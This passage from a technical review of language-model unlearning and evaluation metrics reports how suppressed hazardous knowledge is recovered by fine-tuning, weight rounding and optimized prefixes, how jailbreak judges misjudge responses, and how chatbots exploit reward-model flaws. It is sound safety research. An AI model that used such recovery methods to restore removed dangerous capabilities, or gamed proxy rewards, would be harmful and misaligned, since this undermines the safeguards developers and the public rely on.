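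However, these figures were measured on the training wordings of each fact. When Yang and Yeung reworded the invented facts, models that had scored as adequate on this measure still retained much of what they were supposed to have forgotten. Their average loss on the reworded facts was 2.82 nats lower than on facts that a model had never learned. KL reversion, gradient ascent and NPO all had this fault. A statistical test found remaining knowledge of the forget set in 77–87% of the models these methods produced. Subtracting the weight change generalized better to new wordings but damaged what the models should have kept.

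The TOFU result is therefore good evidence that restoration distorts a model's predictions less on the wordings tested, but weaker evidence that the model has lost the facts. Restoration also requires a checkpoint from before the model learned the forget set, which may not exist for facts the model learned early in pretraining.

### The suppression-scope dilemma

In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) use the term "suppression-scope dilemma" for the problem of choosing which answers an unlearning method should make less likely. If the method suppresses only the exact text in the forget set, the model can still give the same information in other words, but suppressing everything related removes answers that the model could also have learned from the retain set.

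They proved a simple lower bound on the damage. For a given prompt, let A be the set of suppressed answers, and let ρ be the total probability that the reference model gives to A. If training pushes the probability of A down to α or less, and α is below ρ, then

largest difference in the probability of any set of answers ≥ ρ − α

KL(reference ‖ unlearned) ≥ ρ log(ρ/α) + (1 − ρ) log[(1 − ρ)/(1 − α)]

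The first line follows because A is a set of answers whose total probability differs by at least ρ − α between the two models. Suppose the forget set contains a news article about an executive's resignation, and a shorter report in the retain set mentions the same event. The reference model might assign a probability of 0.3 to answers that mention the resignation. Reducing that probability to 0.01 causes a KL divergence of at least 0.78, and reducing it to 0.0001 causes one of at least 2.15. If the suppression succeeds, no choice of optimizer or learning rate can avoid this error.

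The same bound applies to refusal training, because making a refusal almost certain suppresses every other answer. Cong and colleagues point out that a refusal target is exactly right only when the reference model would also refuse. A suppression target is right only when the reference model gives the suppressed answers almost no probability.

One test used 232 questions that each asked about one forgotten author and one retained author. Each model's response was scored on how much it overlapped with the correct answer for each author. After NPO, the score for retained authors was 0.165, compared with 0.246 for the reference model. The score for forgotten authors was 0.310, above the reference model's 0.282. NPO had therefore removed too much about the retained authors and too little about the forgotten ones, within the same answers.

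### Losses with an explicit target

Newer methods try to estimate the reference model's predictions. Cong and colleagues start from the change that the forget set made to the log-probability of each answer:

Δ(y, x) = log p_full(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x)

If training on the forget set raised an answer's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69, and subtracting it from the answer's log-probability brings the probability back to 0.3. EASE estimates Δ with two small assistant models. The first learns the forget set and similar retain examples, and the second learns only those retain examples. EASE subtracts the first assistant's logits from the full model's and adds back the second's, each with its own weight.

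On the questions about two authors, EASE scored 0.259 for retained authors and 0.245 for forgotten ones. Cong and colleagues count the low score for forgotten authors as a success, but it is below the reference model's 0.282, so EASE may have removed slightly too much. EASE was closer to the reference model than two other methods were in how strongly it favored correct answers over wrong ones. EASE applies its correction during text generation, so the original model still contains the knowledge.

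SHIFT, Luong and Chen's method, estimates the target from an earlier checkpoint. It moves the current weights part of the way back toward that checkpoint, which weakens everything the model learned since then. It then trains briefly on the retain set to restore what those data support. The remaining change should come mostly from weakening what the model learned from the forget set. If the weights moved halfway back and a token's log-probability ended up 1 lower, SHIFT doubles that change and sets the target 2 below the original value. It trains the model to match these targets, discards the temporary weights, and repeats from the new model.

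In a simplified model where predictions change in proportion to the weights, this procedure leads exactly to the reference model. In a real test before the full method was built, it captured about 80% of the true difference in log-probability on the forget set. The loss is lowest at the estimated target, so extra training should bring the model closer to the target instead of pushing it past. SHIFT's privacy leakage was −23, +6 and +6 at the three highest learning rates. It was −97 and −74 at the two lowest, so the model still needed enough training to reach the target.

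Across nine TOFU tests, SHIFT's results on four measures differed from the reference model's by an average of 0.019, compared with 0.071 for NPO. SHIFT did less well on news articles from MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting books and news. The model's score for knowledge of the articles it was meant to forget fell only from 0.644 to 0.572, while the reference model scored 0.328. Like restoration, SHIFT needs a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set.

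Shkabrii and colleagues chose a target that needs no earlier checkpoint. Their method, PINT, tries to make the activations Z that precede each forgotten token statistically independent of the token X. It minimizes

λ × HSIC(Z, X) + retain loss

where HSIC is a measure of dependence that equals zero only when Z and X are independent, and λ sets the strength of forgetting. Unlike RMU, PINT doesn't require all the activations to become the same. A model can still give different answers about an author's father and mother, as long as its activations don't reveal the true ones. Shkabrii and colleagues also proved that HSIC limits how often the model can predict the forgotten tokens beyond what guessing would achieve.

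Across eight tests, PINT had the best average trade-off between forgetting and usefulness among the methods compared. But complete independence would also go too far for ordinary text. A model that has never seen a sentence can still predict many of its words from grammar and context, so the reference model's activations would not be independent of those words. Developers still have to choose λ, and for personal records or copyrighted books the right value depends on a reference model they don't have.

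### Whether a retrained model is the right standard for hazardous knowledge

The reference model is a natural standard for unlearning private data, because the purpose is to undo the effect of particular records. The case for it is weaker with dangerous knowledge. Suppose a developer removes 100 papers about a pathogen from the training data and retrains. If the retrained model can still work out a dangerous procedure in those papers from textbooks, an unlearned model that matches it would keep the same danger. It would then be better for the unlearned model to know less than the retrained one.

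*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes separate names for two goals. "Untraining" removes the influence of the specific examples in the forget set, as a privacy request requires. "Unlearning" uses those examples to identify a wider body of knowledge or behavior and removes all of it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) defines the second goal in terms of capabilities. Its forget set contains examples of what the model should no longer be able to do, and its retain set contains examples of what it should still be able to do. Neither set has to come from the original training data.

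*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that "unlearning" should refer only to attempts to match a reference model trained without the data to be forgotten. On this view, lower accuracy on dangerous questions mainly shows control over the model's output. If the reference model has a capability, unlearning shouldn't suppress it, and a developer who wants to suppress it anyway should describe that as a different objective. The paper accepts an approximate reference where full retraining is infeasible, if researchers specify which one they use.

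Both sides agree that the two goals need different tests. Retraining a large model without all its hazardous knowledge is usually impractical, so *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* compared its results on WMDP with the original model. Shkabrii and colleagues instead set a target of 25% accuracy, because a model without the knowledge should do no better than guess among four options. Developers can then stop when accuracy falls to 25%. Accuracy far below that would be a warning sign, because a model needs some knowledge to avoid the correct option consistently.

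But a model can score 25% because it has lost the knowledge, its activations are scrambled whenever the topic comes up, or it has become generally incoherent. According to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), methods that steer activations can produce nonsensical behavior instead of cleanly removing a capability, and further training can often recover the knowledge. If the reference model is no longer the standard, developers can accept overshooting on dangerous facts, but they still need to avoid damaging related harmless knowledge. A biology student's question may contain the same terms as the forget set, and the model still needs to answer it correctly.

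## Whether unlearned knowledge is gone or hidden

A model that stops answering questions about dangerous biology may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it in its weights without expressing it. The difference matters most when developers publish a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, puts most gradient-based unlearning methods at the weakest of three levels, where ordinary prompts no longer bring out the knowledge but it may survive. The main evidence that knowledge survives comes from experiments in which researchers slightly altered an unlearned model and its scores went back up. Critics reply that some of these alterations could have taught the model the answers.

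### Recovery after ten harmless examples

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared unlearning with ordinary refusal training in three versions of Zephyr-7B. One was trained with RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, and another with NPO, which lowers the probability of the answers the model is meant to forget. The third was trained with DPO to refuse questions on the same topics.

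The test was the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 four-option questions. Łucki and colleagues took the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer, so a model could not score badly just by refusing. All three versions scored below 30%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. The researchers then tried several ways to recover the lost accuracy.

| Intervention | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
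|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Adding an optimized prefix to each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing activation directions linked to the training | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, compared with 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO. By this measure, RMU was easier to undo than refusal training. NPO was harder to undo, but it also did more damage to general knowledge, lowering MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%.

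The retain set excludes the hazardous material, and ten examples could hardly teach a model the answers to about 400 more questions, so most of those answers were probably in the weights already. Reading the intermediate layers changes neither the weights nor the prompt, so the 48.2% for refusal training is also good evidence of surviving knowledge. The same method found almost nothing in the RMU model, although ten examples were enough to restore its accuracy, so a failed search of this kind doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

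Multiple-choice accuracy is also weak evidence of whether the model could help anyone. With some of the optimized prefixes, the RMU model could again hold a conversation about the test questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

### Retraining on independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had instead dated from 1949, and the model had learned that year. If unlearning truly removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. Formally,

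I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

Researchers can't compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a retraining test. They collected facts that reveal almost nothing about each other and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. If accuracy on those 157 returns, the model must have kept them, since the retraining facts don't contain the answers.

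The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with RMU, with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, and with training on wrong answers. This is far above what guessing would produce. If the original model scored 70%, a model that guessed among four options would have a rate of 36%. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten facts.

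Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on invented birthdays and then had it unlearn them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A control model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly all of this information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does, may overstate how well unlearning removes what a model learned in pretraining.

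A high recovery rate is strong evidence that knowledge was hidden, but a low rate doesn't prove it was removed. Deeb and Roger note that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. Recovery can also be low because the model no longer works. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), modest retraining raised an RMU model's accuracy on forgotten topics by 27 percentage points, while some other models recovered little because their general behavior had collapsed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's test to a new method and reports markedly lower accuracy after retraining on cybersecurity questions.

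### Recovery after rounding the weights

Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that this can reverse unlearning. Models unlearned with methods that include a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

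Rounding moves each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With N bits, the step is the largest weight in a group divided by 2^(N−1). If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33, both values become 25 at 4 bits and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they become 29.7 and 32.8, so the change survives. Unlearning usually makes small changes like this because developers use low learning rates and a retain loss to protect the model's other abilities.

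One test used the Harry Potter novels, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. The table shows how closely the model's continuations of passages matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL retain loss | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
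| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

This is the clearest evidence that unlearning can hide text without removing it. Simple rounding uses no data, so it can't teach a model passages from a novel. The retrained model's score did not rise, so rounding alone doesn't raise the score. Unlearning can therefore leave fine-tuned text recoverable, although Deeb and Roger found weaker recovery for fine-tuned facts with two of their methods.

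However, the experiment reveals only knowledge hidden by small weight changes. Larger changes may remove the knowledge or hide it in a way that survives rounding. Zhang and colleagues tried a higher learning rate on the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. With one method, the score on the novels stayed at 0 after 4-bit rounding, but the model's score on general factual questions fell from 6.7 to 0.

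### Tests that may supply the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many tests can't distinguish knowledge the model kept from knowledge the test added, though they do not claim that unlearning works.

Their first example is the optimized prefix that raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%. Identifying one of four options takes 2 bits of information. To specify the correct answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 questions therefore takes

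1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits

The prefix has 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The prefix could therefore, in principle, contain the whole answer key. Feng and colleagues' figure for the information needed is somewhat high. A model given 40% of the answers and guessing the rest would also average 55%, and storing those answers takes only 1,040 bits.

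But a prefix with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. Łucki and colleagues optimized it on only six questions, so the search didn't use the answers to the rest. The search also compared the unlearned model's activations with the original model's, which could have added some information from the original model to the prefix, though only through those six questions.

Feng and colleagues tested whether a prefix can carry answers by training a copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the biology test until it overfitted. They optimized a prefix for this copy using seven questions, then gave the prefix to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, which they interpret as a sign that the prefix carried answers. But the prefix could also have helped the original model use biology knowledge it already had, since that model had not undergone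 unlearning. Optimizing a prefix on a copy that had not been trained on the test would help separate the two explanations.

In their second example, they turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of them. Its accuracy rose significantly on the remaining questions, which were about other invented authors. The benchmark must contain patterns that help a model guess, so a rise in accuracy after retraining on TOFU is weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless a model that never learned the facts shows a smaller rise.

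Deeb and Roger answer this objection for the invented birthdays with a control model, so RMU's high recovery there is convincing. They had no such control for facts from pretraining and relied on choosing independent facts. Łucki and colleagues' result depends on how little a model could learn from ten examples. Feng and colleagues say that five retain-set examples restored performance to 62.4%, but those five came from the forget set. The correct comparison is the 61.6% from ten retain-set examples, which is nearly as high.

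Third, Feng and colleagues found that the result depends on the answer format. With the optimized prefix, the RMU model chose the right letter 53.9% of the time but wrote the right answer only 26.3% of the time. Fine-tuning also restored accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the four letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, particularly for NPO. Models tended to recover with fewer examples when the retraining data matched the format used for unlearning. Testers can therefore miss hidden knowledge by using the wrong format, or overstate how much the model can express by checking only letters.

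They propose two principles for future tests:

- **Minimal information injection:** the test should add as little information to the model as possible, and researchers should state how much an attacker may add.
- **Downstream task awareness:** the test should cover the ways people will use the model, including written answers.

The rounding experiment does well on both, since it adds no information and scores written text. Yang and Yeung didn't retrain the models before testing them, so their evidence that many models still recognized reworded facts is also hard to dismiss as injection.

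### Shared sentence structure

Harmless training data may restore more unlearned knowledge when its topic is closer to what was unlearned. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, supported this view. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, training it on passages about Harry Potter seemed to restore more than training it on text about wizards in general, which restored more than meaningless filler.

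*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in that comparison. The datasets differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues trained on each dataset for the same number of steps and compared the best results, most of the difference disappeared. On the Harry Potter task, even the filler worked about as well as the relevant passages.

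They then separated the effect of topic from that of sentence structure. A Llama-2 7B model unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors and was tested on their full names. One retraining set contained other facts about the same authors. The other contained questions about the names of different authors, worded almost the same way as the test questions. In one comparison, 23 steps on the second set restored 80% of the forgotten names, while 47 steps on the first restored none. The percentages are rough with so few authors, but the gap is large. Feng and colleagues' objection is weaker here because the model had to write each full name exactly and could hardly guess it from other people's names.

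The likely explanation is that unlearning mostly suppressed the standard opening of the answer ("The full name of the author is ...") and left the model's knowledge of the name largely intact. When Yoon and colleagues supplied that opening, which contained only details already in the question, the model completed it with the correct name 90% of the time. Refusal training, similarly, often changes mainly the opening of a response.

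In a second experiment, retraining a model on trivia about other fictional worlds restored its answers about Harry Potter. Retraining on passages about Harry Potter had little effect, even though the passages contained the answers to five of the ten test questions. A third experiment used biomedical text with the key terms replaced by nonsense words. Retraining on this text restored nearly all the lost performance, but the test had only five questions. The text also still contained some of the original terms, so the experiment did not fully separate the effect of the text's structure from that of its topic.

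Yoon and colleagues also found that refusal-trained models recovered faster than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO. This agrees with Łucki and colleagues' comparison of NPO and refusal training, but not with their result for RMU.

Their remedy is to reword the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, so the model can't lower the loss by suppressing a single sentence pattern. After enough unlearning steps, neither retraining on similar questions nor supplying the opening brought back any names. The model also kept more of its knowledge about other authors. But these tests target the weakness the rewording was designed to fix, so other methods might still recover the names.

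A filter that blocks training data on forbidden topics may not be enough for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Harmless questions with a familiar structure could pass the filter, and training on them could still restore the unlearned answers.

### What the word "unlearning" should promise

Yoon and No, who worked on the relearning study, also wrote *Position* with Jun. Its proposal to reserve the word "unlearning" for attempts to match the retrained reference model has a formal version, in which the unlearned models and the retrained models must differ by no more than a stated tolerance τ:

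Dist(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ

Researchers can choose how to measure the distance, but they must measure it from a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting real-world knowledge, has no such model, so by this definition it measures suppression, as WMDP does. TOFU has one, but some later studies leave it out and count wrong answers as forgetting.

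This standard also gives recovery tests a control. Researchers would apply the same retraining or rounding to the reference model and check whether the unlearned model gains more accuracy, not only whether its accuracy returns. They would then no longer mistake the effect of benchmark patterns that help both models for hidden knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise recommends comparing the unlearned model with a retrained reference, in internal representations as well as answers.

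*Position*'s definition differs from Deeb and Roger's when a fact also appears in the retain set. Under *Position*'s definition, the unlearned model should keep the fact, while Deeb and Roger's would require the weights to contain no trace of it.

*Position* also asks for tests of skills that a model gained from the forget set. Suppose a developer trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and now has to remove the influence of that data. The model could refuse every question in the data and still be better at mathematics because of it. A test that tries to recover particular facts would not detect the remaining skill.

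One objection is that many users only need a model that doesn't reveal certain information. The paper agrees that this goal is valuable but notes that further training could restore the information such a model withholds. It would also accept "unlearning" as a broad term with qualifiers, as in "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", as long as each qualified term commits researchers to a specific guarantee and baseline.

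## How researchers check surrogates and the metrics that judge them

Researchers found many of the failures described so far by comparing a surrogate with a second measurement. This comparison is misleading if the second measurement is poor, so they also have to check the metrics they use to evaluate surrogates.

### Checks on a surrogate

Five checks cover most of what researchers do to test a surrogate:

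1. Plot the surrogate and a measure of the goal together as optimization proceeds. If the goal peaks while the surrogate keeps improving, as in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves, the plot shows roughly where to stop. It holds only for that optimizer and that data, and a goal that is still improving at the end of the plot may get worse later.
2. Set the surrogate to its best value directly, without an optimizer, as Zhu and colleagues did by supplying the opening phrase. If the goal is still out of reach, a better optimizer is unlikely to help. The check works only when someone can write down the optimum, and nobody can write down the answer that a reward model would score highest.
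3. Measure the goal with a trusted stand-in, such as a gold reward, an answer key or a retrained reference model. This makes thousands of measurements affordable, but it can't reveal an error that the stand-in shares with the surrogate.
4. Keep the surrogate and change the optimizer. If a stronger search improves the surrogate but not the goal, the surrogate is at fault. If it improves both, the first search was too weak, which is what the gradient-masking checklist tests for. Two optimizers that agree don't rule out a third that finds a flaw.
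5. Read samples, including random ones and those with the best surrogate scores. Reading can turn up failures that nobody thought to measure, such as the gardening joke that three judges counted as harmful help. It gives only a rough idea of how common they are. If a reader finds no failures in 50 random samples, the true rate could still be about 6%.

Plotting, trusted stand-ins and changes of optimizer all require a number for the goal, and that number comes from an evaluation metric.

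### Judges of harmful answers

The three judges that Zhu and colleagues tested put the attack success rate on Gemma-2 at up to nearly 40%, when the true rate was about 10%. They misjudged incomplete and unfaithful responses, which newer models give more often, but didn't count direct refusals as successes. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the judges' developers had worked with older models, which mostly either refused or complied.

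A judge's error rate therefore depends on the model under test. Suppose a judge detects every success, never counts a refusal as a success, and wrongly counts 40% of incomplete or unfaithful responses as successes. Two models each give harmful help 10% of the time. The first refuses 80% of the time and gives incomplete or unfaithful responses 10% of the time, so the judge reports a success rate of 14%. The second refuses 5% of the time and gives incomplete or unfaithful responses 85% of the time, so the judge reports 44%, about three times the first model's rate, even though both models give harmful help equally often.

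StrongReject agreed with the human labels better than HarmBench's and JailbreakBench's judges did, although it was the smallest of the three, with 2 billion parameters compared with 13 and 70 billion. However, the comparison slightly favors StrongReject. It gives a score from 0 to 1, which Zhu and colleagues converted to a yes or no using a cut-off of 0.6. They chose that cut-off because it best balanced missed successes and false alarms on the same 800 responses they used to measure agreement. A fairer test would choose the cut-off using some of the labels and measure agreement on the rest.

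Zhu and colleagues also built their own judge by prompting Llama-3.1-70B to put more weight on whether a response is complete and faithful to the request, and to reason before giving a verdict. The model sometimes refused to rate sensitive text, so they also wrote an agreeable opening for its reply. On newer models, this judge's agreement with human labels was up to 9% higher than other judges'. But they measured this on the same responses they had used to find the other judges' faults, so agreement could be lower on new responses.

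Raters may find it easier to compare two responses than to decide whether one is harmful, so Zhu and colleagues added a second judge that compares the response to an attack with an answer from a model without safety training. This judge does not need a threshold between harmful and harmless, but its result depends on how harmful the comparison answer is.

### Why accuracy is not enough for a reward model

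Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. They measure this by the reward variance,

V = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²]

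where y is one of the chatbot's own answers to the prompt x, and r̄(x) is the average score of those answers.

Suppose a chatbot gives a good answer half the time and a poor one the other half. One reward model scores the two answers 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both are perfectly accurate because they rank the good answer higher, but the variances of their scores are 0.000025 and 0.25. Suppose also that the chatbot's choice depends on a single parameter, the log-odds of the good answer. The slope of the average reward with respect to that parameter is 0.5 × 0.5 × the gap in scores, which is 0.0025 for the first reward model and 0.25 for the second. At the same learning rate, the chatbot therefore learns 100 times more slowly from the first.

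Multiplying the first reward model's scores by 100 would fix this example. Rescaling helps less when a reward model's scores vary widely across answers the chatbot never gives but only slightly across the answers it does give.

Razin and colleagues proved that, other things being equal, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to raising either the true reward or the proxy, however accurate the proxy is.

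To test this, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs from Pythia-2.8B, the chatbot they would later train, and from a public dataset of other models' answers. They also made a perfectly accurate but unhelpful reward by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. The table shows three of the five reward models and the two versions of the true reward.

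| Reward | Variance | Accuracy, chatbot's own answers | Accuracy, public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the chatbot's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each kind | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A benchmark built from the public dataset would rank the first reward model below the next two, although it is the most accurate of the three on the chatbot's own answers.

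The squeezed reward improved the chatbot significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from proxies leveled off sooner, and they can reverse as the chatbot exploits the proxies' errors.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general, because there were few reward models and the researchers had designed one of them to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

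High variance alone isn't enough either. In a second experiment, a public reward model based on Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every chatbot tested, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But the true reward didn't rise with them, because the reward model was too inaccurate.

### What a reward-model benchmark predicts

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Accuracy should therefore predict best-of-n results better than it predicts training results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern.

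Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and the researchers checked that none overlapped with 20 common tests of language models. If a benchmark shares prompts with the tests it is meant to predict, scores on the two can agree for that reason alone.

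Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. Each model's average result correlated with its benchmark score at 0.87. They then used 17 of the reward models to train chatbots with PPO. The benchmark identified the weakest reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced chatbots of similar quality. Training raised the average score on nine tests from 54.1 to close to 60, about the same as for a comparable model trained with DPO.

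Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the chatbot came from different base models, and also when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. With different base models, reward models near the top of the benchmark often failed to improve the chatbot. This fits Razin and colleagues' proof that the best reward model depends on the chatbot. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, rather than use the reward model itself.

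A benchmark can also predict later results because both use the same criteria. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models capture an individual user's preferences. They report that scores on their benchmark correlate more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than scores on earlier benchmarks did. But they judged those results by the same kind of user-specific criteria that define the benchmark's right answers, so some of the correlation comes from that overlap.

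### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can have opposite effects in training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two that write out their reasons before choosing between answers. The paper also measures spurious correctness, the share of correct choices where the written reasons miss the real difference between the answers. In its example, a reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but only because that reply has bullet points.

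| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Lai and colleagues then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Spurious reasons in the reward model's judgments are a plausible cause of the decline, because a chatbot can exploit a preference for bullet points by adding more of them. But the two reward models also differ in other ways, so one pair of runs can't establish that spurious reasons were responsible.

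Accuracy is also a risky training target for this kind of reward model. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for choosing correctly, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they also required sound reasons, accuracy was 76.3% and spurious correctness fell to 29.2%.

The spurious correctness metric also needs checking. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them. It also had the lowest spurious correctness of any model tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%, which may partly reflect its agreement with reasons it wrote itself. Lai and colleagues did compare its verdicts with those of human annotators.

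### Testing unlearning metrics on models with known histories

An unlearning metric should show whether a model still contains the facts it was meant to forget. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 metrics on two sets of models. They trained 30 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on data that included facts about some of TOFU's invented authors, presented in varied forms such as biographies and reworded questions. They trained another 30 on similar data without those facts.

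A metric's faithfulness is the chance that it gives a random model from the first pool a higher score than a random model from the second. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording a model reproduces, has a faithfulness of 0.79. It falls short of 1 partly because a model can match words in the answer that have nothing to do with the fact.

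The models in these pools either learned the facts normally or never saw them, so faithfulness doesn't show whether a metric can detect facts that unlearning has hidden. Dorna and colleagues addressed this with about 400 unlearned models. For each metric, they kept the models that were still useful and that the metric counted as having forgotten. They then rounded the weights to 4 bits, or retrained the models on the forget set, and calculated two robustness scores:

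Q = min(score before rounding / score after rounding, 1)

R = min(rise in the reference model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score, 1)

If a model's ROUGE score rises from 0.30 to 0.40 after rounding, Q is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Rounding can't teach the model anything, so the metric had probably missed some knowledge. Retraining on the forget set does teach the model the facts, so R compares the rise in its score with that of a reference model learning them for the first time. If the reference model's score rises by 0.10 and the unlearned model's by 0.20, R is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5.

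For ROUGE, Q averaged 0.93 because rounding seldom raised the scores much. R averaged 0.48 because many unlearned models regained the facts faster than the reference model learned them. Dorna and colleagues combine Q and R with a harmonic mean, which is pulled toward the lower value, and then combine the result with faithfulness in the same way, giving ROUGE an overall score of 0.70.

They chose the harmonic mean so that a metric could not score well by being stable without being informative, but this protection is weak. A metric that gave every model the same number would have a faithfulness of 0.5. If an unchanging score counts as perfectly robust, the metric's overall score would be 0.67, at least as high as the scores of three of the 12 metrics they tested.

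The robustness formulas also penalize only rising scores. Rounding can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score whatever it knows. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, penalize changes in both directions. If m is the score before rounding and m′ the score after it, their formula is

Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|)

If ROUGE falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the original Q is 1 and the new one is 0.86. They changed the formula for R similarly. The table compares the two sets of results for six metrics. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer a tester has to supply before the model completes it exactly. Exact memorization is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly. Truth ratio compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers. Min-K% uses the least probable tokens in a text to estimate whether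 the model trained on it.

| Metric | Faithfulness (Dorna) | Q (Dorna) | R (Dorna) | Overall (Dorna) | Overall (Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
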